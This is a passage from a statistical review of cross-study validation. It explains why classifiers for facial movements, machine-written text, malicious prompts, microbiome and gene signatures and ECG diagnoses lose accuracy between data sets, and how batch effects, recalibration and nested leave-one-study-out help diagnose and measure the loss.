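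The 17 published methods they list for BP4D+ have average F1 scores between 0.627 and 0.668. Because this range is narrower than ±0.065, the researchers conclude that much of the ranking could be due to chance. But their margin is for one movement in one fold, while a published score is an average over all movements and folds, which varies less. Assuming independent folds, the margin for such an average would be about ±0.013 if the movements also varied independently, and about ±0.038 if they all rose and fell together. A gain of 0.01 is therefore still doubtful, but the difference between the best and worst published methods may well be real.

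They then held out each of five data sets in turn. The data sets differ greatly in how often each movement occurs, partly because of how the images were made. UNBC, for example, consists of recordings of people with shoulder pain. The table shows three of the movements, with a dash where a data set has no labels for that movement.

| Movement | Measure | BP4D | BP4D+ | DISFA | GFT | UNBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
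| Lip corners raised | Share of images | 56% | 58% | 24% | 26% | 14% |
| | F1 when held out | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Upper lip raised | Share of images | 59% | 65% | – | 32% | 1% |
| | F1 when held out | 0.85 | 0.89 | – | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Lips pressed together | Share of images | 15% | 4% | – | 12% | – |
| | F1 when held out | 0.24 | 0.33 | – | 0.15 | – |

F1 would be lower for rarer movements even if the network recognised every movement equally well. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Suppose a network detects a movement in 80% of the images that show it and raises a false alarm on 10% of those that don't. F1 is 0.85 if 58% of images show the movement, 0.66 if 14% do, and about 0.14 if 1% do. The network's AUC could be the same in all three cases.

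Hinduja and colleagues compared each held-out score with the average score on the data sets used for training. Averaged over the 12 movements, F1 fell by 0.19 and AUC by only 0.03. On UNBC, the network's AUC for raised cheeks was 0.84, while its F1 was 0.42. Hinduja and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 throughout, and suggest that the best cut-off depends strongly on the data set.

The paper does not compare these results with models trained on a single data set, and lists this as future work. BP4D+ allows a rough comparison. The average F1 over the 12 movements was 0.60 in cross-validation and 0.57 when the whole data set was held out, and the AUC was 0.87 and 0.83, respectively. The gap is small, but the network tested on the held-out data had extra components meant to improve its performance on new data sets. It was also trained partly on BP4D, which some of the same people collected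 and in which the common movements occur about as often as in BP4D+.

### Detecting machine-written text

The evidence for text is thinner because few studies hold out whole data sets, and the clearest recent matrix covers only two. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four algorithms to distinguish human-written from machine-written text using 30 features, such as the number of paragraphs and the variety of words. They used two public benchmarks: PAN CLEF, which contains essays, news and fiction, and COLING, which is larger and more varied.

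The table shows their F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row is for a rule that labels every text machine-written, and its scores are calculated from the share of test texts that are machine-written, about 64% in PAN CLEF and 63% in COLING.

| Algorithm | PAN CLEF, tested on itself | PAN CLEF, tested on COLING | COLING, tested on itself | COLING, tested on PAN CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
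| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |
| Calling every text machine-written | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 78.4 |

Models trained on PAN CLEF lost between 19 and 30 points on COLING, while models trained on COLING lost almost nothing on PAN CLEF, and some gained. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING may be a more varied training set or a harder test. But most scores outside the first column are close to what the trivial rule gets. The best COLING model flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human-written COLING test texts (74%) as machine-written. The COLING models' scores therefore seem to have dropped so little mainly because they were low to begin with. An AUC would show whether these models can rank the texts at all. *Rethinking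 AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) also reports the share of machine-written texts that a detector catches when it flags only 1% or 0.1% of human ones, which is more relevant where a false accusation would do serious harm.

Pudasaini and colleagues then tested their models on a third corpus, Ghostbuster. The best single model from PAN CLEF scored an average F1 of 64.0, but a combination of all four scored 94.6, close to the scores within PAN CLEF. This looks like good transfer, though it needs confirmation. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the other three models, so one of them may have transferred well by itself. It also describes the combination both as an average of probabilities and as a majority vote.

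### Other text classifiers

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) comes closer to a full leave-one-study-out test. It describes classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are inputs designed to make a language model misbehave. Logistic regression on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, 0.997 on test sets from the same sources, and 0.912 when whole data sets were held out. The 0.912 is a pooled AUC, which has the problems described in the previous section, so the loss of 0.084 from cross-validation is approximate.

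*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports only a few pairs of data sets. The language model Qwen3-8B had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 77.0 within one hate-speech collection, and 64.0 and 71.4 on two others. For another model, NV-Embed, training only a final layer scored less than 2 points below training the whole model within a data set, but up to 7 points below it on other data sets. Someone who looked only at within-study scores would probably have chosen to train only the final layer, which takes less computation.

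*Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) compares detectors on three collections of student writing. BAWE is the largest and most varied of the three, but a detector trained on another collection, AAE, did better on BAWE than the detector trained on BAWE itself. So, unlike in the drug screens, a large and varied collection is not always the best training set.

### Comparing the gaps

| Task and source | Design | Studies | Score | Within-study | Cross-study | Gap |
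|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer, Piccinno and colleagues | Leave-one-in | 18 | AUC | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Colorectal cancer, Piccinno and colleagues | Leave-one-study-out | 18 | AUC | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Parkinson's disease, Romano and colleagues | Leave-one-in | 22 | AUC | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Parkinson's disease, Romano and colleagues | Leave-one-study-out | 22 | AUC | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
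| 20 diseases, Li and colleagues | Leave-one-in | 83 cohorts | AUC | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Drug response, UNO from CTRPv2 to CCLE, Partin and colleagues | Leave-one-in, one pair | 5 | R² | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Facial movements, Hinduja and colleagues | Leave-one-study-out | 5 | AUC | – | – | 0.03 |
| Facial movements, Hinduja and colleagues | Leave-one-study-out | 5 | F1 | – | – | 0.19 |
| Machine-written text, XGBoost from PAN CLEF to COLING, Pudasaini and colleagues | Leave-one-in | 2 | F1 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
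| Machine-written text, XGBoost from COLING to PAN CLEF, Pudasaini and colleagues | Leave-one-in | 2 | F1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Malicious prompts, *When Benchmarks Lie* | Leave-one-study-out | At least 6 | AUC | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.08 |

Gaps can't be compared across measures because the scales differ. A model that has learned nothing scores about 0.5 on AUC and 0 on R², while its F1 depends on how common the positive class is. The facial-movement rows come from the same predictions on the same images, but the gap is six times as large on F1 as on AUC.

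Gaps in R² and AUC aren't directly comparable, even after dividing each by the within-study score's distance from guessing. The drug-response gap of 0.21 is nearly twice the Parkinson's gap of 0.11, but UNO lost a quarter of its R² while the Parkinson's models lost half of their advantage over guessing. This doesn't mean the drug model transfers twice as well, because losing a given share of R² isn't equivalent to losing the same share of an AUC's distance from 0.5. The within-study tests also differ in difficulty. The drug screens' random splits test on cell lines the models saw in training, and the facial-movement gaps are measured from a pooled score over several data sets.

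Comparisons on a single measure can also mislead. The review *Toward AI-Driven Detection of Asymptomatic Chronic Conditions* lists four microbiome studies with both internal and external AUCs. In three of them the AUC fell, from 0.90 to 0.82, from 0.945 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.73. The last pair, from Li and colleagues, compares a within-cohort average for all 20 diseases with a cross-cohort average for intestinal diseases only. When both averages cover the same diseases, the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.64 for all diseases and from 0.81 to 0.73 for intestinal ones. In the fourth study, the AUC was 0.85 internally and 0.86 with whole data sets held out. The review describes that study's pipeline as optimized, so the result is strong evidence of transfer only if the researchers optimized it without looking at the held-out scores.

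## Why performance falls between studies, and how to find the cause

The gaps in the previous section ranged from almost nothing to 0.30, but the cause of a gap cannot be inferred from its size. Two studies may differ in how they recruited people, how ill their patients are, how they define the outcome, which instruments they use and how they process their samples. Some of these causes need only a new cut-off, while others need different training data or a separate model for each group of patients.

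There are two ways to split P_s, the distribution of inputs x and outcomes y in study s:

P_s(x, y) = P_s(x) × P_s(y | x) = P_s(y) × P_s(x | y).

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but people with the same inputs still have the same risk. In prevalence shift, the share of ill people, P(y), changes, but ill people and healthy people each have the same mix of inputs as before. In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) changes for some reason other than prevalence, so the same measurements come with a different risk. One cause can produce more than one of these shifts. For example, an instrument that reads too high changes both the recorded inputs and the risk that goes with a given reading, although the disease is the same.

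### Changes in the inputs

Suppose a blood marker is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in healthy people and 1 in patients. The difference between a random patient and a random healthy person has mean 1 and variance 2, so the patient has the higher value with probability Φ(1/√2) = 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability is the marker's AUC. A cut-off of 0.5 flags 69% of patients and clears 69% of healthy people, so the balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) is 0.69.

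A second laboratory's instrument adds 1 to every reading. This does not change the order of the readings, so the AUC stays at 0.76. But with the old cut-off, sensitivity rises to 93% and specificity falls to 31%, which lowers balanced accuracy to 0.62. Moving the cut-off to 1.5 brings balanced accuracy back to 0.69.

A constant shift can lower the AUC of some algorithms but not others. If a model adds up weighted gene activities, a constant shift in each gene changes every patient's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. A decision tree compares each marker with a fixed cut-off, so a shift can move patients across it. A tree with one split at 0.5 gives only two scores, which makes its AUC equal to its balanced accuracy, and here both fall from 0.69 to 0.62. Random forests and XGBoost combine many such trees and can have the same problem to some degree.

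Platforms can differ in precision as well as in level. If the second instrument adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each reading, the variance doubles in both groups and the AUC falls to Φ(1/√4) = 0.69. A new cut-off cannot recover this loss, because the error changes how the readings rank the patients.

The patients can also differ. In the electrocardiogram sources that Leinonen and colleagues combined, the average age was 50 at the Shandong hospital and between 58 and 63 in the other four. About 60% of Shandong's recordings were normal. Models trained on any of the other sources did best when tested on Shandong's data, and some scored higher there than in their own cross-validation. Younger patients with mostly normal recordings may be easier to classify. Part of the advantage could also come from the sinus rhythm labels, which a model trained on the other sources had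 filled in for Shandong's abnormal recordings.

It is often unclear whether a difference in the inputs comes from the patients or the laboratories. *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) plots gene activity from six tuberculosis studies so that similar samples lie close together. Three studies overlap, and the other three lie far from them. The plot would look much the same whether the distant studies had enrolled people from other populations or had only processed the blood samples differently.

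### Changes in how common the outcome is

Study design often determines how common the outcome is in a data set. Gao and colleagues list six public studies of colorectal cancer and gut bacteria, in which the share of participants with cancer ranges from 42% in Austria to 58% in China. These shares don't reflect how common the cancer is in either country, because the studies recruited patients and healthy people in roughly equal numbers.

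For the blood marker, a model trained on such a study would learn the rule

log-odds of disease = x − 0.5,

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of being ill divided by the chance of being healthy. Someone with a reading of 1 gets a risk of 62%. If a clinic uses the model for screening, and only 1 in 100 people there is ill, the correct rule subtracts a further log(99) = 4.6, and the same person's risk is 1.6%. The AUC is 0.76 in both places, so a performance matrix of AUCs would show no loss even though the model's predicted risks are useless for screening.

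The electrocardiogram sources differ in a similar way. Right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, appears in 30% of recordings from the Chinese competition databases and 1.5% of those from Shaoxing and Ningbo. The competition's organisers probably chose recordings to have enough examples of each diagnosis, whereas hospital archives contain recordings from whichever patients came in.

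### Changes in the relation between inputs and outcome

None of the 21,348 recordings in the German electrocardiogram source is labelled with right bundle branch block, although 1,118 are labelled with the incomplete form. It is very unlikely that none of these patients had the full condition. The German database probably stores it under another code, so the label has a different meaning there. Leinonen and colleagues left the diagnosis out of the score whenever it was missing from the training or test source.

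Such differences are harder to notice when every source uses the label. Atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter are related rhythm disorders, and in four of the sources fibrillation is between 3 and 25 times as common as flutter. In the data from Shaoxing and Ningbo, flutter is 4.5 times as common as fibrillation (8,060 recordings against 1,780). A difference this large probably comes from how the hospitals assigned the labels. A model trained on those data would label many cases flutter that cardiologists at another hospital would call fibrillation, and it would lose points on both diagnoses even if it read the signals perfectly. Software assigned some labels and cardiologists assigned others, and PhysioNet, which published the combined data, did not correct for this.

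The relation can also change because a study recruited patients with another form of the disease. In a table of breast-cancer data sets from Parmigiani's talk, 58% of the tumours in the Memorial Sloan-Kettering data had oestrogen receptors, compared with 99% in ST1, one of the two combined data sets. Tumours with and without these receptors behave differently, so a model trained on a mixture could do well partly by telling the two types apart, which doesn't help in ST1. Bernau and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the tumours with receptors. They could not do the same for treatment, because some data sets contained only treated patients and others only untreated ones. A model trained on untreated patients predicts how the disease develops without treatment, but in treated patients a gene that marks a good response to the drug may matter more.

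Finally, a disease may have different causes in different places. Gao and colleagues cite research suggesting that colorectal cancer develops differently in populations with different rates of diabetes, smoking and obesity. Suppose ten independent markers each rise by 0.5 standard deviations in the training study's patients, and the model adds them up. If m of them also rise by this amount in the test study's patients, the AUC there is Φ(0.5m / √20).

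| Markers that also work in the test study | AUC there |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

Patients in the test study may have other markers that would predict their disease just as well, but the model has learned nothing about them.

### When a batch effect follows the outcome

Now suppose the marker is useless, with the distribution N(0,1) in everyone. In the training study, the laboratory processed all the patients' samples in one batch and the healthy people's samples in another, and the patients' batch added 1 to every reading. The recorded values are N(1,1) for patients and N(0,1) for healthy people, as for the real marker. The useless marker therefore has an AUC of 0.76 in this study and 0.50 in any study without the same fault. Because batch and outcome vary together (they are confounded), we cannot tell from the data which of them causes the difference.

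Cross-validation within the study cannot reveal the problem, because every fold contains the same link between batch and outcome, as in the X-ray example at the start. Holding out whole batches doesn't help, because each batch contains people of only one class, so AUC can't be calculated within it. Subtracting each batch's average removes the false difference, but it would also remove a real one.

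The marker would also look useful if the confounding were only partial. Let p be the share of patients whose samples are in the raised batch, and q the share of healthy people. A random patient and a random healthy person are in the same batch or in different ones, and working through the cases gives

AUC = 0.5 + 0.26 × (p − q).

The useless marker scores 0.66 with p = 80% and q = 20%, and 0.34 with those values swapped. It scores 0.50 when p = q, which is why laboratories that expect batch effects assign samples to batches at random, or place equal shares of patients and healthy people in each.

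Small batch effects add up when there are many measurements. If the patients' batch raises each of 100 useless, independent genes by 0.3 standard deviations, each gene alone has an AUC of 0.58, but their sum has an AUC of 0.98. A nearly perfect cross-validation score from thousands of genes can therefore come from distortions too small to notice in any single gene.

The artefact also makes the model worse in other studies. Suppose the study measures the real marker from the first example along with the useless one, and the two are independent. Both separate the classes equally well in the training data, so the algorithm gives them equal weight. Their sum has an AUC of Φ(2/√4) = 0.84 within the study. In other studies the useless marker only adds noise, and the AUC falls to Φ(1/√4) = 0.69. A model that used the real marker alone would have an AUC of 0.76 in every study. Of the 0.15 drop, 0.08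 is due to the artefact inflating the within-study AUC, and 0.07 is due to the model giving weight to the useless marker.

In Ma and colleagues' RNA sequencing experiment, study and disease status were almost completely confounded, because one study contained only cancers and another only healthy tissue.

Confounding can come from the mix of tumour types in a study as well as from the laboratory. *Confounding Effects in "A Six-Gene Signature Predicting Breast Cancer Lung Metastasis"*, by Culhane and Quackenbush, raises this problem for a published set of genes meant to predict whether a breast cancer will spread to the lungs. If one type of tumour spreads there more often than others, genes that mark that type will appear to predict the spread, but they will fail in a study that enrolled only patients with that type.

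Cross-study validation exposes confounding only if the studies do not share it. If every research group stores its patients' samples longer than its healthy volunteers' samples, and storage raises the marker, the useless marker scores 0.76 in every cell of the matrix.

### Simulations that changed one source at a time

Zhang, Bernau and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of different sources of heterogeneity on loss of accuracy*, used the same kind of simulation as the breast-cancer experiment but varied each kind of difference between studies separately. Their collections of studies covered several diseases and included data from microarrays, RNA sequencing and shotgun sequencing of gut bacteria.

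They looked at three differences between studies:

- how common known clinical characteristics are, such as the stage of the tumour
- how strongly the genes are correlated with one another, which can depend on batch, platform or the share of tumour cells in a sample
- the true model that links genes and clinical characteristics to the outcome

A figure in Parmigiani's talk shows the design for microarray and RNA sequencing data. All the differences remain in the baseline. Four other conditions each make one change, which is to balance clinical characteristics, filter the genes, use the same hazard in every study, or use the same model in every study. Three more combine the same model with balanced characteristics, filtered genes, or everything. The filter presumably kept genes whose correlations agree across studies. The researchers calculated within-study and cross-study C-indexes for each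 condition.

Zhang and colleagues found that cross-study scores were lower than within-study scores, as expected. Differences in clinical characteristics and gene correlations made "very limited contributions" to the loss, but giving every study the same true model greatly reduced it. These results held for several diseases and all the types of data. The abstract describes the effects only in words and does not give the percentage of the loss that each source explains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most easily identified differences are not necessarily the most harmful, and that unidentified ones, for example from unmeasured confounding, may matter more. Zhang (2020) states this more firmly in the doctoral dissertation *Statistical and computational methods for addressing heterogeneity in genomic data*, writing that the most identifiable sources "are not the primary ones".

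Changes in gene correlations matter little for models like ridge regression, which spread the weight over many genes, because the changes partly cancel out. But they can matter a lot for a model that relies on one stand-in gene. Suppose only gene A affects the outcome, with the same distributions as the blood marker, but the algorithm has picked gene B because the two genes are correlated. B's AUC is Φ(ρ/√2), where ρ is the correlation between the genes within each class. If ρ is 0.9 in the training study and 0.5 in the test study, the AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.64.

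In the earlier breast-cancer simulation, one study's true weights failed on several other studies, which also supports the conclusion. Parmigiani's slides add evidence from 14 published ovarian-cancer models that his group had tested on 10 data sets. The group calculated each model's average hazard ratio, which is 1 if its risk score is unrelated to survival, with and without a common method of batch correction. The ratios ranged from about 0.9 to 1.65. Correction raised about half of them and lowered the rest, none by more than 0.07. If differences between laboratories that this method can detect were the main reason for the models' weak performance, correcting them should have helped more.

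However, the simulation may not separate laboratory errors from real differences in biology. In the earlier simulation, an algorithm estimated each study's "true" model from the real study. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, any batch effect that was confounded with the outcome in a real study became part of that study's true model. Giving all studies the same model would then remove these batch effects along with the real differences in biology. It would also remove differences caused by random error in the estimates from small studies. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the mix of patients and the correlations between genes reduce accuracy only slightly by themselves, but weaker evidence that laboratories have little effect, since a laboratory's errors can also change the measured relation between genes and outcome.

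The C-index also does not detect errors in cut-offs and predicted risks. A simulation scored by calibration would probably show that the easily measured differences matter more.

Gao and colleagues varied a similar list of differences in simulated data on gut bacteria and found a larger role for the inputs. They built three populations from real colorectal-cancer studies, choosing the three whose samples overlapped least. The training data came from a study from the United States and Canada and one from China, and the test data came from an Austrian study. They linked ten of 1,267 kinds of microbe to the disease, making five more common in patients by a factor of 1.05 to 1.1 and five less common by the same factor.

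To vary the difference between the two training populations, the researchers mixed their average profiles:

v₁(α) = αv₁ + (1 − α)v₂.

If a microbe makes up 2% of the bacteria in the first population and 1% in the second, setting α to 0.4 gives a population in which it makes up 1.4%. With α = 0 the two training populations are the same, and with α = 1 they differ as much as the real studies do. In a second scenario, all the data came from one population and only the training sets had batch effects. In a third scenario, the researchers varied how many of the disease's ten microbes were the same in the training and test data.

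Accuracy fell markedly as the diseases in the training and test data became less alike, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues. But batch correction also improved accuracy when the populations differed, so differences in the inputs must have been lowering it. The choice of populations may explain why the results disagree on this point. A disease that changes a microbe by at most 10% is easy to miss when populations differ twofold in that microbe, as in the example above. Zhang and colleagues used whole collections of real studies and did not select the most different ones. Researchers who compare very different populations should therefore not assume that differences in the inputs are harmless.

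### Can a classifier name the source?

A quick first check is to train a classifier to predict which study each record came from. If the studies had the same distribution, the classifier could do no better than always predicting the largest study. Leinonen and colleagues did this with their five electrocardiogram sources, training a residual network on 70% of the pooled recordings and testing it on the other 30%.

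| Inputs | Share of recordings assigned to the right source |
|---|---|
| Signal, age and sex | 96.9% |
| Signal, age, sex and diagnoses | 97.3% |
| Diagnoses only | 62.5% |
| Always naming the largest source | 42.4% |

The diagnoses alone identify the source better than the trivial rule, so the sources differ in how often they record each diagnosis. But with only the diagnoses, the network assigned more of the American recordings to Shaoxing and Ningbo than to the American source. Most of the information about the source is in the signal, age and sex, and adding the diagnoses to these barely improves the result. The experiment does not show whether the network recognised the patients, the recording equipment, or something incidental like the amount of padding at the ends of the signal. Training it on age and sex alone, or on signals cut to the same length, would help to distinguish these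 explanations.

Leinonen and colleagues recommend this kind of check as standard practice, but high accuracy in identifying the source does not prove that the differences harm the diagnostic model's performance. In their results, Shandong supplied more than a fifth of all recordings and the network's overall error rate was 3.1%, so it must have recognised at least 86% of Shandong's recordings. Yet models trained on other sources performed best on Shandong. The source classifier can use any difference it finds, including differences that the diagnostic model doesn't use. If the second laboratory in the marker example also added 1 to a hundred markers that the model doesn't use, a classifier could identify the laboratory almost without error, and the model's AUC would still be 0.76.

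Low accuracy in telling the studies apart doesn't prove that they are compatible either. Suppose half the people in each of two studies are ill. In the first study, the marker is N(0,1) in healthy people and N(1,1) in patients, and in the second it is the other way round. The marker has the same overall distribution in both studies, so a classifier that sees only the marker can't tell them apart. But a model trained on the first study to predict illness would have an AUC of 0.24 in the second.

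The researcher can learn more by repeating the check on healthy people only. Two studies that differ only in how many people are ill will then be indistinguishable, while differences in instruments, processing or background population will remain. As in cross-validation, all records from one person should go into the same part of the data.

### Comparing and recalibrating the scores

The next step is to compare the model's scores in the test study with those in the training study, separately for ill and healthy people. Recalibration then measures how far the predicted risks are off. The researcher takes some patients from the test study whose outcomes are known and fits

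new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

If the model transfers perfectly, a is 0 and b is 1. The table shows how the blood marker model from the training study would perform in several invented test studies. Balanced accuracy is calculated at the original cut-off of 0.5. Half the people in each study are ill, except in the screening clinic.

| Test study | Mean in healthy people | Mean in patients | AUC | Balanced accuracy | a | b |
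|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the training study | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| Instrument adds 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −1 | 1 |
| Screening clinic, 1% ill | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | −4.6 | 1 |
| Instrument adds random error | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patients have milder disease | 0 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Marker unrelated to the disease | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

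An instrument that reads too high and a drop in prevalence both lower a and leave b at 1, so they can't be distinguished by recalibration. They can be distinguished by the scores of healthy people, which rise if the instrument reads too high but don't change if prevalence drops. Similarly, an imprecise instrument and milder disease both reduce b to 0.5, but the imprecise instrument increases the standard deviation of healthy people's scores from 1 to 1.41, while milder disease doesn't affect those scores.

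Recalibration cannot change the AUC as long as b is positive, because it keeps all patients in the same order. It can therefore repair only the part of the loss that doesn't come from worse ranking. The chest X-ray classifier described at the start, which still ranked oedema images well but missed almost every case, mostly needed a new cut-off. The Rotterdam model that overestimated the risks of Amsterdam's cardiac surgery patients needs its log-odds lowered by roughly 1. Such adjustments would not help in the case shown in the last row of the table.

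The number of cases limits how precisely a researcher can estimate a and b, so a small test study may support only an estimate of a, with b left at 1. The recalibrated model should be scored on patients who were not used to recalibrate it.

### Matching patients and restricting the platform

If recalibration leaves a loss in AUC, the researcher can look for its cause by making the studies more alike and testing again. The simplest way to match populations is to keep only comparable people, for example those with the same stage of disease. Weighting discards fewer patients. Suppose that 50% of the patients in study A and 20% of those in study B are over 60. To give A the same age mix as B, each older patient in A gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each younger one a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The researcher then retrains the model on the weighted patients and tests it on B. Weighting has a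 cost in precision. With 100 patients in A, the weighted data are worth about as much as

100² / (50 × 0.4² + 50 × 1.6²) = 74

patients with equal weights. If the score from A to B improves anyway, age was probably part of the problem. If it doesn't, age is less likely to be the cause, but the studies may still differ in something that neither of them recorded.

To check whether the platform matters, the researcher can compare scores for pairs of studies that used the same platform with scores for pairs that didn't. With eight studies, four on each of two platforms, 24 of the 56 cross-study scores are for pairs on the same platform and 32 are for pairs on different platforms. Lower scores for pairs on different platforms suggest that the platform matters, unless the studies on the two platforms also differ in region or type of patient. A common platform may not be enough to prevent a drop,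 since all eight studies in the breast-cancer experiment used the same family of microarrays and performance still fell between studies.

Differences in software are easier to remove than differences in instruments, provided the raw files are available. Ma and colleagues processed the raw files of all 1,470 lung samples with a single pipeline, so the large gaps they found for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease are unlikely to come from differences in how laboratories processed their files.

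### Rebuilding the matrix after each change

After each change, the researcher should rebuild the whole matrix, including the diagonal. Otherwise a change that lowers every score, within and between studies, might look like a successful repair because the gap has shrunk. In the invented example from earlier, hospital D's scores with hospitals A, B and C were all close to guessing. Suppose the researcher finds that D's patients are older, that D used a different instrument, and that D counted any return to hospital as the outcome, while the others counted only returns for the same disease. The table shows average AUCs, also invented, after various repairs.

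| Change | Six scores that involve D | Six scores among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.697 |
| Match ages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Use only measurements that both instruments make well | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Use the same outcome definition | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Same definition and only those measurements | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| All three changes | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Changing the measurements alone raises D's scores by only 0.005, so a researcher who tried only that would have dismissed the instrument as a cause. But once the outcome is defined the same way everywhere, the same change adds 0.06, because better measurements can't help much while the model is predicting the wrong outcome. So it is worth testing changes in combination as well as one at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did in their simulation.

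Removing patients or measurements can lower scores simply because the models have less to learn from. To check for this, the researcher can remove the same number of patients at random and compare the scores with those from the deliberate removal. Some changes will also seem to work by chance, especially after many attempts. To test whether an improvement is larger than chance would produce, the researcher can bootstrap the difference between the old and new matrices, using the same resampled patients for both.

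If some of D's samples are still frozen, a more direct test is to have hospital A's laboratory measure them again, mixed in random order with A's own, and score A's model on the new measurements. If the model now ranks D's patients well, D's laboratory caused the loss of performance. If it still fails, the laboratory is a much less likely cause, and the researcher should look at how D defined the outcome and which patients it enrolled. Measuring the samples again doesn't undo damage from before they were frozen, so the test can rule out D's instruments as the cause but not the way D's staff collected and stored the samples.

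## Choosing settings and batch corrections without spoiling the test

In the previous section, the researcher kept the repairs that raised hospital D's scores, so the final score of 0.69 is a doubtful forecast for a new hospital. The same problem arises whenever someone tries several settings, algorithms or corrections and reports the best cross-study score.

When a researcher tries several settings on a held-out study and reports the best score, chance alone makes that score too high on average. Suppose ten strengths of the ridge penalty work equally well in the study, each with a true AUC of 0.70 and the standard error of about 0.05 calculated earlier for 50 ill and 50 healthy patients. The ten models rank the same patients, so their errors are correlated, say at 0.8. The highest of the ten AUCs then averages about 0.734, an excess of 0.034. Averaging each penalty's score over six such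 studies before choosing cuts the excess to 0.014. The excess also grows with the number of options tried, and with two penalties instead of ten it would be only 0.013 in one study.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured similar effects on 2,047 tabular data sets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Choosing between model configurations by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and keeping the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. Including the test data in the averages used for scaling changed the AUC by at most 0.005. But Roth split each table at random, so the training and test parts had nearly the same averages. When two studies have very different averages, a correction that uses the test study's averages can change the score a lot.

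### Nested leave-one-study-out

To avoid this problem, the researcher sets aside one study, the outer study, for the final score and makes every choice without it. The other studies take turns as the inner study, and the scores on them decide the settings.

```
for each outer study v:
    for each setting t:
        for each inner study u other than v:
            train a model with setting t on all studies except v and u
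            I(t, u) = score of that model on study u
        M(t) = average of I(t, u) over the inner studies
    choose the setting with the highest M(t)
    train a model with that setting on all studies except v
    W(v) = score of that model on study v
report every W(v) and their average

choose the final setting by ordinary leave-one-study-out on all S studies
train the final model on all S studies with that setting
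```

With S = 6 studies, there are six outer folds with five inner folds each, or 30 inner folds in total, and every inner model trains on four studies. Trying ten settings takes 300 inner models and 6 outer ones. Choosing the final setting takes another 60, and the final model brings the total to 367.

Many of these models are duplicates. The model trained without A and B is trained twice, once with A as the outer study and once with B. There are only 15 pairs of studies to leave out, so 150 inner models are enough. The six outer models are also among the 60 used to choose the final setting. The total is then 150 + 60 + 1 = 211, if the algorithm always produces the same model from the same data.

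Suppose F is the outer study, and a weak, a medium and a strong penalty average 0.66, 0.69 and 0.68 on the other five studies. The researcher chooses the medium penalty, and the resulting model scores 0.65 on F. The strong penalty would have scored 0.69 there, but the researcher still has to report 0.65, because a developer preparing a model for a new hospital would have made the same choice.

The selected settings may differ between outer folds, so the average of the W(v) describes the whole procedure, including how settings are selected, not a single setting. If the selected settings range from the weakest penalty to the strongest, the inner scores probably can't be used to tell the settings apart. Any other choice that depends on scores or outcomes, such as the genes, the algorithm or the batch correction, also has to be made inside the loop. The researcher may leave hospital D out of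 a training set because of the inner scores, but D still has to be used as an outer study.

The procedure works less well with few studies. With three, each inner model trains on a single study, and a penalty that suits a model trained on one study may be too strong for the outer model, which trains on two.

### Settings tuned in one study and used in another

Researchers usually choose settings by cross-validation within the training study. This tends to select too little regularisation (a penalty on model complexity) for the model to predict well in other studies, because patterns that exist only in the training study can improve the cross-validation score.

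In a simplified case, an algorithm estimates the weight of each predictor and multiplies it by a factor c between 0 and 1. The true weights have a part that all studies share, with variance 1 across predictors, and a part specific to each study, with variance 0.5. The estimates add an error with variance e. The factors that give the lowest expected squared error in the weights are

same study: c = 1.5 / (1.5 + e)

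another study: c = 1 / (1.5 + e).

With e = 0.5, the best factor is 0.75 for new patients from the same study and 0.50 for patients from another study. With a very large training study, e is close to 0 and the factors are close to 1 and 0.67. Cross-validation in a large study would therefore choose almost no shrinkage, although a model for other hospitals should still reduce its weights by a third. Like recalibration, reducing all weights equally changes predicted risks but not the AUC. Real penalties reduce some weights more than others and can change both.

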